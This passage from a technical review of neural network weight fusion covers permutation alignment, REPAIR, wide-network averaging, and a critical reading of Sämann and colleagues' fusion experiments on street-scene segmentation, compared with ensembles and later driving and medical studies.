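In 2020, Singh and Jaggi proposed optimal transport fusion, which lets a unit in A correspond to several units in B, say 70% to one and 30% to another, instead of requiring one-to-one pairs. The method measures how much each unit in A differs from each unit in B. It then finds the table of shares that minimizes the total difference, weighted by share, while making every unit's shares add up to the same total. It uses this table to rewrite B's layer in terms of A's units, averages the two layers, and adjusts the next layer's incoming weights to fit before moving on.

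The drawback of this flexibility is that blending B's units, unlike reordering them, generally changes B's function, because applying ReLU to a blend of units gives a different result from blending their ReLU outputs.

Jordan and colleagues report the method's best zero-shot result (without any training after fusion) for two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The lowest accuracy on the line between them was 77%, which is far better than guessing. But both parents were above 93%, so a better matching of units could not be the whole solution.

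### Variance collapse and REPAIR

Jordan and colleagues traced much of the remaining loss to the strength of the signals inside the fused network. Even after alignment, paired units are only loosely similar, with a typical correlation of about 0.4. If both units have variance σ² and correlation ρ, then at alpha = 0.5 the averaged unit in the first layer has the variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/2) = σ²(0.5 + 0.5ρ)

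before the nonlinear step. At ρ = 0.4 this is 0.7σ², a loss of 30%. The ensemble formula for two members is the same. In an ensemble the variance that disappears is error, whereas inside a fused network it is part of the signal that the next layer needs.

If every layer lost 30%, less than 3% of the variance would remain after ten layers. The calculation strictly holds only for the first layer, but measurements show the same pattern. In a 35-layer fully connected network, the variance fell almost to zero by the last layer, and in ResNet-50 it fell to less than a tenth. Units in the later layers then give nearly the same output for every input, and the network can no longer distinguish between images. Jordan and colleagues call this variance collapse.

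Their correction, REPAIR, rescales the signals after alignment and averaging:

1. Run training examples through both parents and record the mean and standard deviation of each hidden unit or image channel.
2. Average the parents' values, using the fusion coefficient, to get a target mean and standard deviation for the fused network.
3. Insert temporary normalization layers that bring the fused network's signals to these targets, and pass about 5,000 training examples through it to set them.
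4. Absorb the corrections into the existing weights and remove the temporary layers.

The procedure does not change the fused network's size. It needs data but no further training, so the results still count as zero-shot. In a network with batch normalization after every convolution, applying REPAIR only to the convolutions is equivalent to re-estimating the batch normalization statistics, as in the last step of stochastic weight averaging. Also correcting the residual blocks' outputs raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 53.2% to 56.5%.

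The table gives accuracy in percent at alpha = 0.5, and the barrier that remains in percentage points.

| Network and data | Aligned average | After REPAIR | Remaining barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0 | 94.1 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | below 1 | 56.5 | 20.1 |
| ResNet-50 at double width, ImageNet | below 1 | 64.2 | 12.9 |

REPAIR makes a large difference, but the fused network does not match its parents in any of these cases. A developer who fused two ordinary ResNet-50 networks would lose about 20 points of accuracy compared with using one of them.

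The choice of normalization also explains an apparent contradiction between earlier studies. Singh and Jaggi could not remove the barrier for ResNets with a powerful matching method, yet Ainsworth and colleagues removed it with simpler ones. Jordan and colleagues noticed in the published code that Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced batch normalization with layer normalization. Layer normalization rescales the signals afresh for every input instead of using stored statistics as batch normalization does, which probably stops the losses from accumulating. For a ResNet-20 at eight times the usual width, the aligned average reached 90.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with layer normalization and 32.3% with batch normalization. After REPAIR, batch normalization did better, with 94.4% against 93.2% for layer normalization.

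### How well the conjecture holds up

The best evidence for the conjecture comes from wide networks trained on easy data. Entezari and colleagues found near-zero barriers for wide fully connected networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Ainsworth and colleagues achieved the same for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 when the network was many times wider than normal, but a barrier remained at normal width.

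In Entezari and colleagues' experiments, the barrier grew sharply beyond a few layers, which initially looked like serious evidence against the conjecture. Variance collapse seems to account for most of this growth, since Jordan and colleagues found that the barrier for VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers stayed small and roughly constant after REPAIR. But REPAIR changes the weights after averaging, and the conjecture is about permutations alone. REPAIR's success shows that aligned networks contain compatible features, which is weaker than the conjecture's claim that a straight line of low loss connects them.

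ImageNet remains the hardest case. Weight matching and related methods cut the loss barrier there by 67% compared with plain averaging. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that wider networks would do better, and the double-width ResNet-50 supports this, but a barrier of 12.9 points is still large. Ainsworth and colleagues also failed to find connected solutions early in training, and they suspect that permutations are only part of the explanation, particularly for narrow networks.

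Much of the evidence concerns pairs of networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak claim, that a suitable reordering exists for each pair of networks, from a strong one, that a single reordering of each network connects it to all the others at once. Earlier experiments support only the weak claim. The paper gives some first evidence for the strong claim, finding that barriers among three networks fell as the networks got wider.

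### Can the fused network beat its better parent?

On MNIST, Ainsworth and colleagues' fused network had a lower test loss than either parent. They also fused parents trained on different data. They split CIFAR-100 so that one network trained on 80% of the images from the first fifty classes and 20% of those from the rest, while the other trained on the reverse. After weight matching, the fused network had a lower loss on the combined test set than either parent, but not a higher accuracy. An ensemble of the two parents and a single network trained on all the data both did better than the fused network.

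The fused network was also better calibrated than either parent, which is consistent with its loss being lower even though its accuracy was not higher. Jordan and colleagues repeated the experiment with REPAIR and ordinary batch normalization, and their best fused network had a loss of 1.30, compared with 1.73 in the original study. They attribute part of the improvement to the better architecture.

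Each parent in this experiment was weak on half of the classes, which left a lot of room for improvement. When both parents have trained on the same data, fusion mostly recovers part of the performance lost by averaging on tasks harder than MNIST. An improvement in loss also doesn't rule out new errors. Ainsworth and colleagues themselves ask whether merging makes a network forget rare examples, and they recommend a thorough audit of any merged network before it is used.

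### Very wide networks without reordering

Very wide networks may not need alignment. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged independently trained networks with their units in their original order. As the networks became wider, the accuracy of the average rose until it was close to that of the parents. Randomly shuffling one parent's units before averaging made little difference.

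The table compares the loss of accuracy at the midpoint, in percentage points, with and without weight matching. The networks were 16 times their normal width, or 32 times for ResNet-20. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothing.

| Network and data | Original order | Weight matching |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 |
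| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The table shows that reordering isn't necessary at these widths, but it doesn't prove that reordering does harm, because each figure is the mean of three fusions and the results varied considerably.

The explanation differs from the one behind weight matching. Consider a layer with incoming signals a and weights W in each network. If the average of the parents' signals reaches the layer, averaging the weights gives

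½(W_A + W_B) × ½(a_A + a_B) = ¼(W_A a_A + W_B a_B + W_A a_B + W_B a_A)

The last two products are interference, because they pass one network's signals through the other network's weights. In very wide networks these products are close to zero, a property that Ito and colleagues call reciprocal orthogonality, so the two networks operate side by side within the same weights. But in the two-unit example, both interference terms are −x for positive x, which cancels the two correct contributions.

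For the argument to carry through the whole network, ReLU must also act almost linearly on the mixture of the two networks' signals. If both conditions hold, the output of layer number ℓ is

fused output = alpha^ℓ × output of A + (1 − alpha)^ℓ × output of B

At the last layer, the fused network's logits are a scaled-down ensemble of the parents' logits. Measurements supported this, since the fused logits in the widest networks pointed in almost the same direction as the ensemble's.

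The method needs calibration because of this scaling. With four layers and alpha = 0.5, the fused logits are one eighth of the ensemble's average. If the ensemble gives two classes logits of 8 and 0, its confidence in the first class is 99.97%. The fused network has logits of 1 and 0, so it picks the same class with a confidence of only 73%. Ito and colleagues corrected this by multiplying all the logits by a single number, which they estimated on 20% of the test images. They measured the loss on the other 80%. Without this correction, a loss barrier remained even at large widths.

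A safety system that acts on confidence would therefore need labelled data to set the multiplier before using such a network. A multiplier set on daylight images might not suit images taken at night.

Under this formula, the fusion coefficient also no longer reflects the parents' real shares. With four layers, an alpha of 0.6 gives A a share of 0.6⁴/(0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴), or about 84%.

The effect also depends on how the networks were trained, because it relies on weight matrices of low rank, which weight decay encourages. Such matrices have far fewer independent directions than their size allows. When Ito and colleagues weakened the weight decay, the formula no longer held and the networks were no longer connected.

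However, the number of weights between two hidden layers grows with the square of the width, so a network 32 times as wide needs roughly a thousand times the computation, while an ensemble of two normal-width networks needs only twice the computation of a single one. The ensemble is therefore the better choice for saving computing power in a car. The result matters more for theory, since it shows that finding the right order is not the only way for independent networks to become compatible.

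### Reordering units to reduce interference

Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, combine the two ideas by reordering units to minimise the interference terms rather than to make the two networks as similar as possible. One version estimates the interference from the weights alone, and the other from activations on unlabelled inputs.

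For each layer, this is a quadratic assignment problem, which is harder than a linear one because how good a pairing is depends on the other pairings. The method first allows fractional pairings, improves them in small steps, then converts them into a true reordering. It can treat each layer separately.

The table gives test accuracy in percent at alpha = 0.5, averaged over three pairs of networks trained on the same data. The parents' column gives the average accuracy of the two parents, not that of the better one.

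| Network and data | Parents | Plain average | Weight matching | Low interference (activations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97.6 | 93.4 | 97.6 | 97.1 |
| VGG-11, normal width, CIFAR-10 | 86.7 | 60.9 | 80.4 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-20, 16 times width, CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 92.0 |
| VGG-11, double width, CIFAR-100 | 65.6 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 64.6 |
| ResNet-20, 32 times width, CIFAR-100 | 74.5 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 73.2 |

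The VGG-11 result on CIFAR-10 is the most important for practical use, because the network has its normal width and fusion reduces accuracy very little. Some fused networks are more accurate than their parents, but only by 0.3 points or less, which is within the variation between pairs. So the method recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy but doesn't clearly improve on a single parent, whereas an ensemble normally would.

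The researchers also compared fused networks with ensembles when the parents had trained on different data. In one pair, each network had learned a different five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Both kept five outputs, so the first output stood for class 0 in one network and class 5 in the other. Here the method adds the parents' weights instead of averaging them, which avoids the shrinking logits. For ResNet-20 at 16 times its normal width, the fused network reached 83.3% accuracy and the ensemble 79.5%. In the other two comparisons, with VGG-11 and with networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the fused network was slightly less accurate than the ensemble. Weight matching did worse than plain averaging in all three, perhaps because networks with different tasks have few similar units to match.

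These are the results that come closest to premise 3 for independent starts, though they are limited to small images.

### Flipped signs in transformers

Many current language models have another symmetry besides permutation. They use RMSNorm, which divides a list of signals by its root mean square. Flipping the sign of one signal doesn't change its square, so the root mean square stays the same. If the weights that read and write this signal also change sign, the model computes the same function as before. Layer normalization subtracts the mean first, so flipping the sign of one signal would change the result.

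*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that alignment must find both an order and a sign for each unit. If the sign is negative, a unit has a strongly negative correlation with its true partner, so ordinary matching does not select that partner. Matching units by the absolute value of the correlation solves this, and the sign can then be read from the correlation itself. In tests on models with seven or eight billion parameters and a known random reordering, ordinary matching recovered about half of the order, while matching by absolute value recovered all of it.

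Sweeney trained two language models with ten million parameters from different seeds for 1,000 steps. The loss barrier was 1.68 with plain averaging, 0.66 after reordering, and 0.42 after reordering with signs, a total reduction of 75%. The fused model was still worse than the two original models. Because the models were tiny and trained very little, the result is only weak evidence about fusing independently pretrained language models of normal size.

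A separate experiment isolates the effect of order and sign. Averaging two models fine-tuned from the same 500-million-parameter parent gave 91% accuracy on a news classification task without any alignment. Sweeney then reordered and flipped the signals of one model, which didn't change its predictions, but the averaged model's accuracy fell to 27%. Aligning the order but not the signs left it at 25%, while aligning both brought it back to 91%. Models with a shared start thus already have the common order that independent networks lack.

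### When the correct match is ambiguous

Alignment methods look better on artificially shuffled copies than on separately trained networks. Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026), in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, show this with neural radiance fields, networks that each store a three-dimensional scene and can render it from new viewpoints. Weight matching recovered every unit when one network was a shuffled copy of the other, but when the two had started from different random weights, the fused network rendered badly degraded images.

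Each unit in a network has an exact match in a shuffled copy, but usually has several poor candidates in a separately trained network. Weight matching fixes a pairing immediately, and a mistake in one layer can cause mistakes in the next. Horioka and colleagues match layers from input to output, using provisional, partly blended matches at first. They sharpen these in stages into a definite pairing, then use it as the starting point for ordinary weight matching.

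At the midpoint between the two networks, plain averaging produced images with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 6.2 decibels, compared with 11.1 for weight matching and 14.4 for the new method. An increase of 10 decibels means a tenfold reduction in squared error. Activation matching scored best, at 16.2, but requires rendering sample views to obtain the activations. A developer who has suitable data should therefore try activation matching before a method based on weights alone. The test covered one pair of seeds on eight synthetic scenes, and even the new method left some blurring at the midpoint.

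### More than two parents

Ideally, fusion could combine as many networks as an ensemble contains. Git Re-Basin includes a procedure for this, which repeatedly aligns one network to the average of all the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that the others are not yet aligned with each other, so their average may be a useless network, and aligning to it has little meaning. The paper proposes merging in pairs instead, so that eight networks become four, then two, then one. This takes more computation, but each step aligns two networks that should both work.

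If all the networks are aligned to one of them, the result can depend on which one is chosen. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) presents a method that maps all the networks into a common ordering without using any of them as the reference. By design, mapping network A to B and then to C gives the same order as mapping A directly to C. Separate pairwise alignments don't guarantee this.

### Methods that rely on further training

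Some methods produce a network that performs poorly immediately after fusion, then train it further. Neuron transplantation, for example, replaces the units that contribute least to one network with important units from the others, rather than averaging weights. It then fine-tunes the result, since the transplanted units were not trained with the network's remaining units.

The method depends on the parents having different useful units. If they are nearly identical, the transplanted units duplicate ones the network already has, so it loses its weaker units and gains nothing new. Plain averaging, by contrast, works well with such parents.

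Neuron interpolation groups similar units from all the parent networks, calculates a combined signal for each group, and then fits the new network's layers to reproduce those signals. Like optimal transport fusion, it allows matches that are not one to one, but it fits the new weights to data, so it lies somewhere between fusion and distillation.

Results after fine-tuning cannot be compared directly with the zero-shot figures above. Further training can repair damage from fusion, but it can also improve a network that was never fused. A fair test would give the better parent the same additional training on the same data and compare it with the fused network.

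## Experiments on street-scene recognition

Sämann and colleagues tested weight fusion on the task they propose it for, labelling every pixel of a street image. With different random seeds, their fused pairs scored between 0.2 and 1.1 points of mean IoU above the average parent. An ensemble of four networks did better than a fusion of the same four. The gains from fusion are fairly consistent but small, and the experiments don't show whether they come from combining two networks or from slightly changing one. Later studies in driving and medicine don't clearly confirm the gains.

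### The safety project behind the study

The German government funded the work through KI Absicherung ("AI assurance"), a project that ran from July 2019 to June 2022. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* gives its budget as €41 million, including €19.2 million of federal money, and lists 24 partners. They included Valeo and Opel, which employed the paper's first two authors. The partners wanted a safety argument for AI functions in cars, that is, documented evidence that developers have found, measured and reduced the known weaknesses. They used pedestrian detection as their example, according to *KI Absicherung*, a project page by fortiss, one of the research institutes involved. DLR's *Trustworthy autonomy* reports that a three-year successor project, Safe AI Engineering, has a budget of €34.5 million.

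Efficiency is a safety issue in this setting. In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) list lack of efficiency among five basic weaknesses of neural networks, because a car's limited hardware restricts how many networks it can run as backups for each other. They recommend ensembles partly because another network can do the same job if one malfunctions. Fusing the networks into one keeps the computation low but removes this backup.

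### Choosing the parents

Sämann and colleagues set three conditions for good parent networks: high cosine similarity, a high score in what they call the oracle test, and low loss on validation data.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two lists of weights:

cosine similarity = (A · B) / (length of A × length of B)

It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A high value suggests that the parents are close enough for their weights to be averaged.

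The oracle test measures how much the parents' errors differ. It works like this:

1. Run all the parents on the same labelled images.
2. Start with the first parent's label for every pixel.
3. Wherever another parent has the correct label, use that label instead.
4. Calculate the mean IoU of the resulting picture.

Suppose there are 100 pedestrian pixels. Parent A finds 80 of them, and parent B finds 75, including 70 that A also finds. The combined picture contains 80 + 75 − 70 = 85 correct pedestrian pixels. If B had found only pixels that A also found, it would contain 80. The test also removes pedestrian labels that A got wrong wherever B has the right label.

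The test needs the correct answers, so a car can't use it on the road. It shows a developer what perfect switching between the parents would achieve. But the score also rises if one parent becomes more accurate, so it doesn't measure variety alone. It also can't reveal errors introduced by fusion, because it never runs the fused network and counts every pixel that both parents get right as correct.

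Meeting either of the first two conditions makes the other harder to meet, so Sämann and colleagues advise developers to adjust the learning rate, or other sources of variation in training, until they find a good compromise.

### The search for alpha

For two parents, the researchers tried values of alpha in steps of 0.05, usually on validation images. This gives 19 mixtures besides the parents. Finer steps improved mean IoU by at most 0.1 points. As a shortcut, the researchers suggest starting at 0.05, continuing for as long as the fused network improves, and then checking whether 0.95 also gives an improvement. If it doesn't, the search can stop.

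The computation needed for a full search grows quickly with the number of parents, so for three and four parents the researchers drew 50 random sets of coefficients and kept the set with the highest mean IoU on the training images. This took a day on two graphics processors.

### Networks and images

The study used two convolutional networks, DeepLabV3+ and HRNet, and a transformer, Segmenter. The researchers trained each network four times per dataset, changing only the random seed. Segmenter had trouble converging on one dataset, which left 20 runs in five groups. Each group of four runs gives six pairs.

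BDD100K is a large collection of driving images taken in varied places and weather. The researchers used 5,000 images for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. They found many objects with the wrong label and marked them to be ignored, which affected about one image in five, so their scores are not directly comparable with other published results on BDD100K.

Cityscapes has more precise labels. The researchers trained on 2,975 of its images and reported results on the 500 validation images, because access to the test set was limited. A lucky choice of alpha could therefore raise these results slightly.

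The street images for changed conditions came from ACDC, with 400 each for fog, night, rain and snow. None of the networks were trained on these images.

### Results for different random seeds

The gains below are relative to the average single network, in percentages or percentage points. Each row is an average over six pairs, which all use the same alpha.

| Network and data | Alpha | Mean IoU | Change in mean IoU | Change in precision | Change in recall |
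|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, BDD100K | 0.10 | 62.24 | +1.10 | +2.92 | −1.34 |
| DeepLabV3+, Cityscapes | 0.10 | 73.94 | +0.53 | +2.19 | −1.40 |
| HRNet, BDD100K | 0.45 | 55.57 | +0.79 | +0.46 | +1.56 |
| HRNet, Cityscapes | 0.10 | 69.65 | +0.23 | +1.20 | +0.63 |
| Segmenter, Cityscapes | 0.05 | 70.88 | +0.34 | +0.30 | +0.22 |

Recognition improved most for small and thin objects. With DeepLabV3+ on BDD100K, IoU rose by 4.67 points for traffic lights, 3.67 for bicycles, 3.46 for traffic signs and 2.10 for pedestrians. It fell by 1.33 points for riders. On Cityscapes, IoU rose by 2.93 points for traffic lights, 1.25 for pedestrians and 1.00 for riders.

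The loss of recall in DeepLabV3+ matters more for safety than these figures suggest. On BDD100K, the single networks missed 25.97% of each class's pixels, averaged over the classes, and the fused networks missed 27.31%, about 5% more. Sämann and colleagues observe that DeepLabV3+ marks fewer traffic lights, pedestrians and other small objects as alpha approaches 0.5, which raises precision and lowers recall. The network may therefore have improved on pedestrians partly by marking fewer false ones, while missing more real ones. Readers can't check this because the paper gives precision and recall only as averages over the classes.

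One possible cause is the training loss, which gave extra weight to rare classes. This encourages a network to predict them too often, so a fused network could gain IoU simply by predicting them less often. But the researchers used the same kind of weighting for HRNet, whose recall rose, so this could be at most part of the explanation.

### Runs "from scratch" with pretrained parts

Sämann and colleagues started these runs with pretrained backbones, according to their appendix, although they describe the runs as training from scratch. The backbone is the large first part of a network, which extracts features from the image. DeepLabV3+'s backbone was pretrained on ImageNet, and Segmenter's on ADE20K, a collection of scenes with labelled pixels. The seed changed the starting weights only in the remaining layers.

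Much of each network therefore started from the same weights, so Sämann and colleagues' results don't conflict with the experiments on independent starts, in which plain averaging usually ruined the network. Their results don't show that networks with independent starts can be fused without alignment.

The layers without pretraining may still have made the fused networks worse. Ramé and colleagues found that starting each parent with its own random final layer improved an ensemble but harmed a fused network. In four of the five groups, the best alpha gave a network close to one of the parents, which would fit this finding.

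HRNet on BDD100K is the exception, with an almost equal mixture at alpha = 0.45. The appendix doesn't describe how its weights were initialized. Averaging independent networks this close to the midpoint would normally give very poor results, so it seems likely that both parents started from the same pretrained weights here too. This experiment is also the study's most convincing case of real combination, since both parents contribute substantially and both precision and recall improve.

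### Combining two networks or slightly changing one

At alpha = 0.1 the fusion formula becomes

fused = B + 0.1 × (A − B)

so the fused network lies one tenth of the way from B to A. Perhaps B would have improved after any small change of this size.

Fusion also shrinks weights that point in different directions. If two parents have weights of equal length and cosine similarity c, then

fused length / parent length = √(1 − 2 × alpha × (1 − alpha) × (1 − c))

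For alpha = 0.1 and c = 0.95, fusion reduces the norm of the weights by less than 0.5%. If the weights are unrelated, so that c = 0, the norm falls by 9%. In such a layer, fusion multiplies B's weights by 0.9 and adds 0.1 times the other network's unrelated weights.

This is most likely in the layers without pretraining. In *The Mean is the Mirage*, Ambekar, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2026) measured the angles between the weights of image classifiers that started from the same pretrained weights but were then trained on photographs, cartoons or sketches. The angles grew with depth and increased sharply at the final layer, which had no pretraining. If two weight vectors have the same length and are at right angles, as unrelated vectors roughly are, their average is about 29% shorter than either one.

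Shrinking the last layer also makes a network less confident, as in the very wide networks of Ito and colleagues. The effect is much milder here. For example, multiplying logits of 4 and 0 by 0.9 lowers the confidence in the first class from 98.2% to 97.3%. An overconfident network can become better calibrated this way without learning anything from the other parent. But the predicted class stays the same, so this can't explain the higher IoU, though changes in the earlier layers might.

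The paper lacks two simple controls that would have helped. One would move B by the same distance in a random direction, and the other would shrink the weights of B's unpretrained layers by 10% without adding anything from A. If either produced a gain of about 1.10 points, A would be unnecessary.

Some evidence suggests that the second parent contributes. When the researchers chose alpha separately for each of the six DeepLabV3+ pairs, the fused networks scored between 61.89% and 62.38% on the BDD100K test images, while single networks averaged 61.14%. A random change to a trained network would be unlikely to help so consistently. However, the comparison is with the average parent, not the better one in each pair.

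### How far apart the parents can be

In a separate experiment, Sämann and colleagues varied the distance between the parents. They fine-tuned copies of a DeepLabV3+ network, already trained for 50 passes through BDD100K, for ten more passes at learning rates from 0.002 to 0.020. They then fused each copy with the starting network, which had a mean IoU of 58.61% on the validation images.

At low learning rates, the two parents were so similar that alpha made little difference. The best fused network came from a learning rate of 0.010. At 0.016 and above, the cosine similarity was below about 0.925, and no value of alpha improved on the starting network. The researchers also tried fusing the starting network with checkpoints from earlier in fine-tuning. The checkpoints that worked best were mostly those near their lowest validation loss, which is the basis for the third condition.

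The value 0.925 does not establish a general limit, because it comes from one starting network and one dataset, and because a high learning rate can make the second parent worse as well as more distant.

The measurement is also problematic because the published code compares almost everything stored in the network, including the running means and variances of batch normalization. These are statistics of the signals, not trained weights, and because variances are always positive, they tend to make two networks look alike. For example, if two networks have unrelated trained weights with a squared length of 1 each, and identical stored statistics with a squared length of 13, their cosine similarity is (0 + 13) / (1 + 13) = 0.93, just above the apparent limit.

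This may help explain why Sämann and colleagues found that changing the seed reduced the similarity only slightly, whereas Fort and colleagues found that independent runs had essentially unrelated weights. The pretrained backbones are another reason. To use the threshold, a developer should compare only the trained weights, layer by layer, and find a new value for their own network.

### The gain in snow

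The largest gain in the study came from fusing two snapshots of a single training run. After 50 passes through the data, the researchers trained DeepLabV3+ for ten more short cycles and saved the weights after each, which gave 11 snapshots including the one from pass 50. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averaged all 11 equally. For their own method, the researchers fused the snapshot from pass 50 with one of the ten later ones. They used validation images to choose the later snapshot and alpha, and the snapshot from the sixth cycle worked best.

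| Mean IoU in percent | BDD100K | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot at pass 50 | 60.81 | 44.34 | 22.08 | 42.08 | 37.28 |
| SWA of 11 snapshots | 61.67 | 44.57 | 22.80 | 42.25 | 36.94 |
| Fusion of two snapshots | 62.05 | 47.38 | 24.95 | 44.60 | 41.56 |

In snow, fusion gained 4.28 points while SWA lost 0.34. Fusion also outperformed SWA in the other conditions, but the fused network scored less than 25% at night, compared with 62% on the ordinary test images.

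The baseline is only one of the two fused snapshots, and Sämann and colleagues don't give the other snapshot's scores on ACDC. If that snapshot alone had reached 41% in snow, almost the whole gain would have come from the additional training rather than fusion.

The researchers also chose the fused network from 190 mixtures (ten partners times 19 values of alpha), but tried only three learning rates for SWA. A fairer comparison would use the same validation images to select the best single snapshot and the best equal average of a few snapshots. The result comes from one training run, so how much the gain would vary between runs is largely unknown.

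On the ordinary test images, both kinds of averaging raised the scores for many of the same classes. Traffic lights gained 5.10 points from fusion and 4.12 from SWA, and pedestrians gained 1.34 and 0.87. Both methods lowered the scores for motorcycles and bicycles by about one point or more.

### Fusion compared with ensembles

For the comparison with ensembles, the researchers returned to the four DeepLabV3+ networks with different seeds.

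| Mean IoU in percent | BDD100K | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single network | 61.14 | 45.48 | 23.32 | 41.99 | 38.45 |
| Ensemble of two | 62.04 | 42.29 | 21.66 | 38.80 | 35.53 |
| Fusion of two | 62.17 | 46.58 | 23.78 | 41.63 | 38.84 |
| Ensemble of three | 62.39 | 46.16 | 24.12 | 42.68 | 38.51 |
| Fusion of three | 62.27 | 46.73 | 23.91 | 41.47 | 38.81 |
| Ensemble of four | 62.88 | 47.35 | 24.78 | 43.40 | 39.61 |
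| Fusion of four | 62.32 | 46.80 | 24.14 | 41.86 | 38.76 |

The rows for four networks give the best comparison because both methods use the same parent networks. On BDD100K, fusion achieved about two thirds of the ensemble's gain (1.18 out of 1.74 points) with a quarter of the running time. Fusion fell further behind in the four ACDC conditions, where the images differed more from the training data. It gained 0.58 points on average, compared with 1.48 for the ensemble. In rain, it was slightly worse than the average single network.

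The ensemble of two networks scores well below the average single network in all four ACDC conditions. Averaging two networks' probabilities rarely does this much harm, so the likely reason is the choice of networks. The researchers picked each pair by its score on the training images, which gave networks 2 and 3 for the ensemble but networks 3 and 4 for fusion. The ensemble's pair had the lowest BDD100K test score of all six possible ensemble pairs. If networks 2 and 3 were poor in bad weather, their ensemble could easily fall below the average of all four networks. The table therefore doesn't show that fusing two networks is better than running both as an ensemble.

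The paper's appendix lists every combination for both methods, which allows a fairer comparison on the BDD100K test images. Over the six pairs, ensembles averaged 62.24% and fused networks 62.14%, with the ensemble ahead in four cases. Over the four groups of three, ensembles averaged 62.52% and fused networks 62.21%, with the ensemble ahead every time. On familiar images, fusing two networks is therefore almost as good as using an ensemble, but with three or four networks the ensemble has a small but clear advantage.

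### Calibration

Fusion had a larger effect on calibration than on IoU. Sämann and colleagues report an ECE on BDD100K of 0.194 for the average single network, 0.159 for the ensemble of four and 0.114 for the fusion of four. Fusion was also better calibrated than the ensemble in fog (0.164 against 0.170), at night (0.158 against 0.192) and in snow (0.182 against 0.187), but not in rain (0.177 against 0.159). For the snapshots of a single run, the ECE on BDD100K fell from 0.246 to 0.111 with SWA and to 0.080 with fusion.

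They also measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of confidence over correct and incorrect pixels. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and higher values make it easier to recognise errors by their low confidence. On BDD100K, the value was 0.720 for the average single network, 0.883 for the ensemble of four and 1.130 for the fusion of four. At night, the three values were 0.646, 0.470 and 1.514. HRNet on BDD100K was an exception, as fusing pairs lowered the value by 0.077.

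These ECE values need to be interpreted with caution because the appendix formula is an unweighted average over the confidence bins, so a few uncertain pixels can affect the result as much as millions of confident ones.

Two of the paper's tables also give different values for the average ECE of the same four DeepLabV3+ networks. It is 0.194 in the comparison with ensembles but 0.065 in the results for pairs (the fused value of 0.034 plus the reported improvement of 0.031). The networks' mean IoU is 61.14% in both tables, so different test images are unlikely to explain the discrepancy. Fusion improves calibration in both tables, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

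It is also unclear whether temperature scaling, a simpler correction, would work as well as fusion. It divides all logits by a single number chosen on validation data, which takes almost no computation. Sämann and colleagues mention that temperature scaling can fail when conditions change, but they don't compare it with fusion. Fusion may itself reduce confidence by shrinking weights, so this comparison would show whether it does more than make the probabilities less extreme.

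### Later studies in driving

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a similar form of averaging in *Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation*, their competition entry for street and outdoor scenes in bad weather. They took an equal average of the weights of networks that started from the same pretrained weights but were trained with different seeds. Their system reached a mean IoU of 59.9% on 38 test scenes with blur, darkness, snow, haze or glare, compared with 49.9% for a much larger network. But they also changed the training data, the sampling of scenes and the architecture. None of their comparisons isolates the effect of averaging, so the result shows only that fusion can be part of a successful system.

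In *AutoMerge*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested fusion on a harder problem, driving a simulated car. They trained one copy of Interfuser, a network that drives using the car's sensor data, on city roads and another on country roads. They then averaged the two copies' weights equally and measured each network's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for traffic violations.

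| Driving score | City | Countryside |
|---|---|---|
| City parent | 79.60 | 28.43 |
| Countryside parent | 25.39 | 42.07 |
| Equal average | 37.45 | 59.87 |

On country roads the fused network did much better than the parent trained for them. In the city it scored less than half as much as the city parent and completed only 49.60% of the route, compared with the parent's 87.82%. TIES, a merging method that discards small changes and resolves conflicting signs before averaging, instead did poorly in the countryside, scoring 33.24 there and 63.37 in the city. Lu and colleagues conclude that none of the five methods they tested effectively preserved the abilities of both parents. They attribute the damage from plain averaging to convolutional layers, where the parents' weights often have opposite signs.

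The paper's own method divides the network into blocks and searches for a suitable merging technique and coefficients for each block. Across language, image classification and driving tasks, it preserved on average 23.55% more of the parents' performance than the other techniques. For this task, though, a car that can detect whether it is in a city could instead switch between the two parents, storing both but running only one at a time.

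The task differs from that of Sämann and colleagues, whose parent networks had all trained on the same images. The result shows that fusing networks trained on different data can badly damage an ability that one parent had, but it doesn't contradict the small gains they found.

### Later studies in medical imaging

Hospitals have a similar reason to fuse networks trained on different data, because each clinic can fine-tune a network on its own images without sharing them, and another clinic may want to use the resulting network. Ambekar and colleagues tested this with five collections of medical images and two vision transformers of the same size, one of which uses smaller image patches. The networks being fused started from the same pretrained weights, and the test images came from a setting that none of them had been trained on, such as another tumour type or another clinic.

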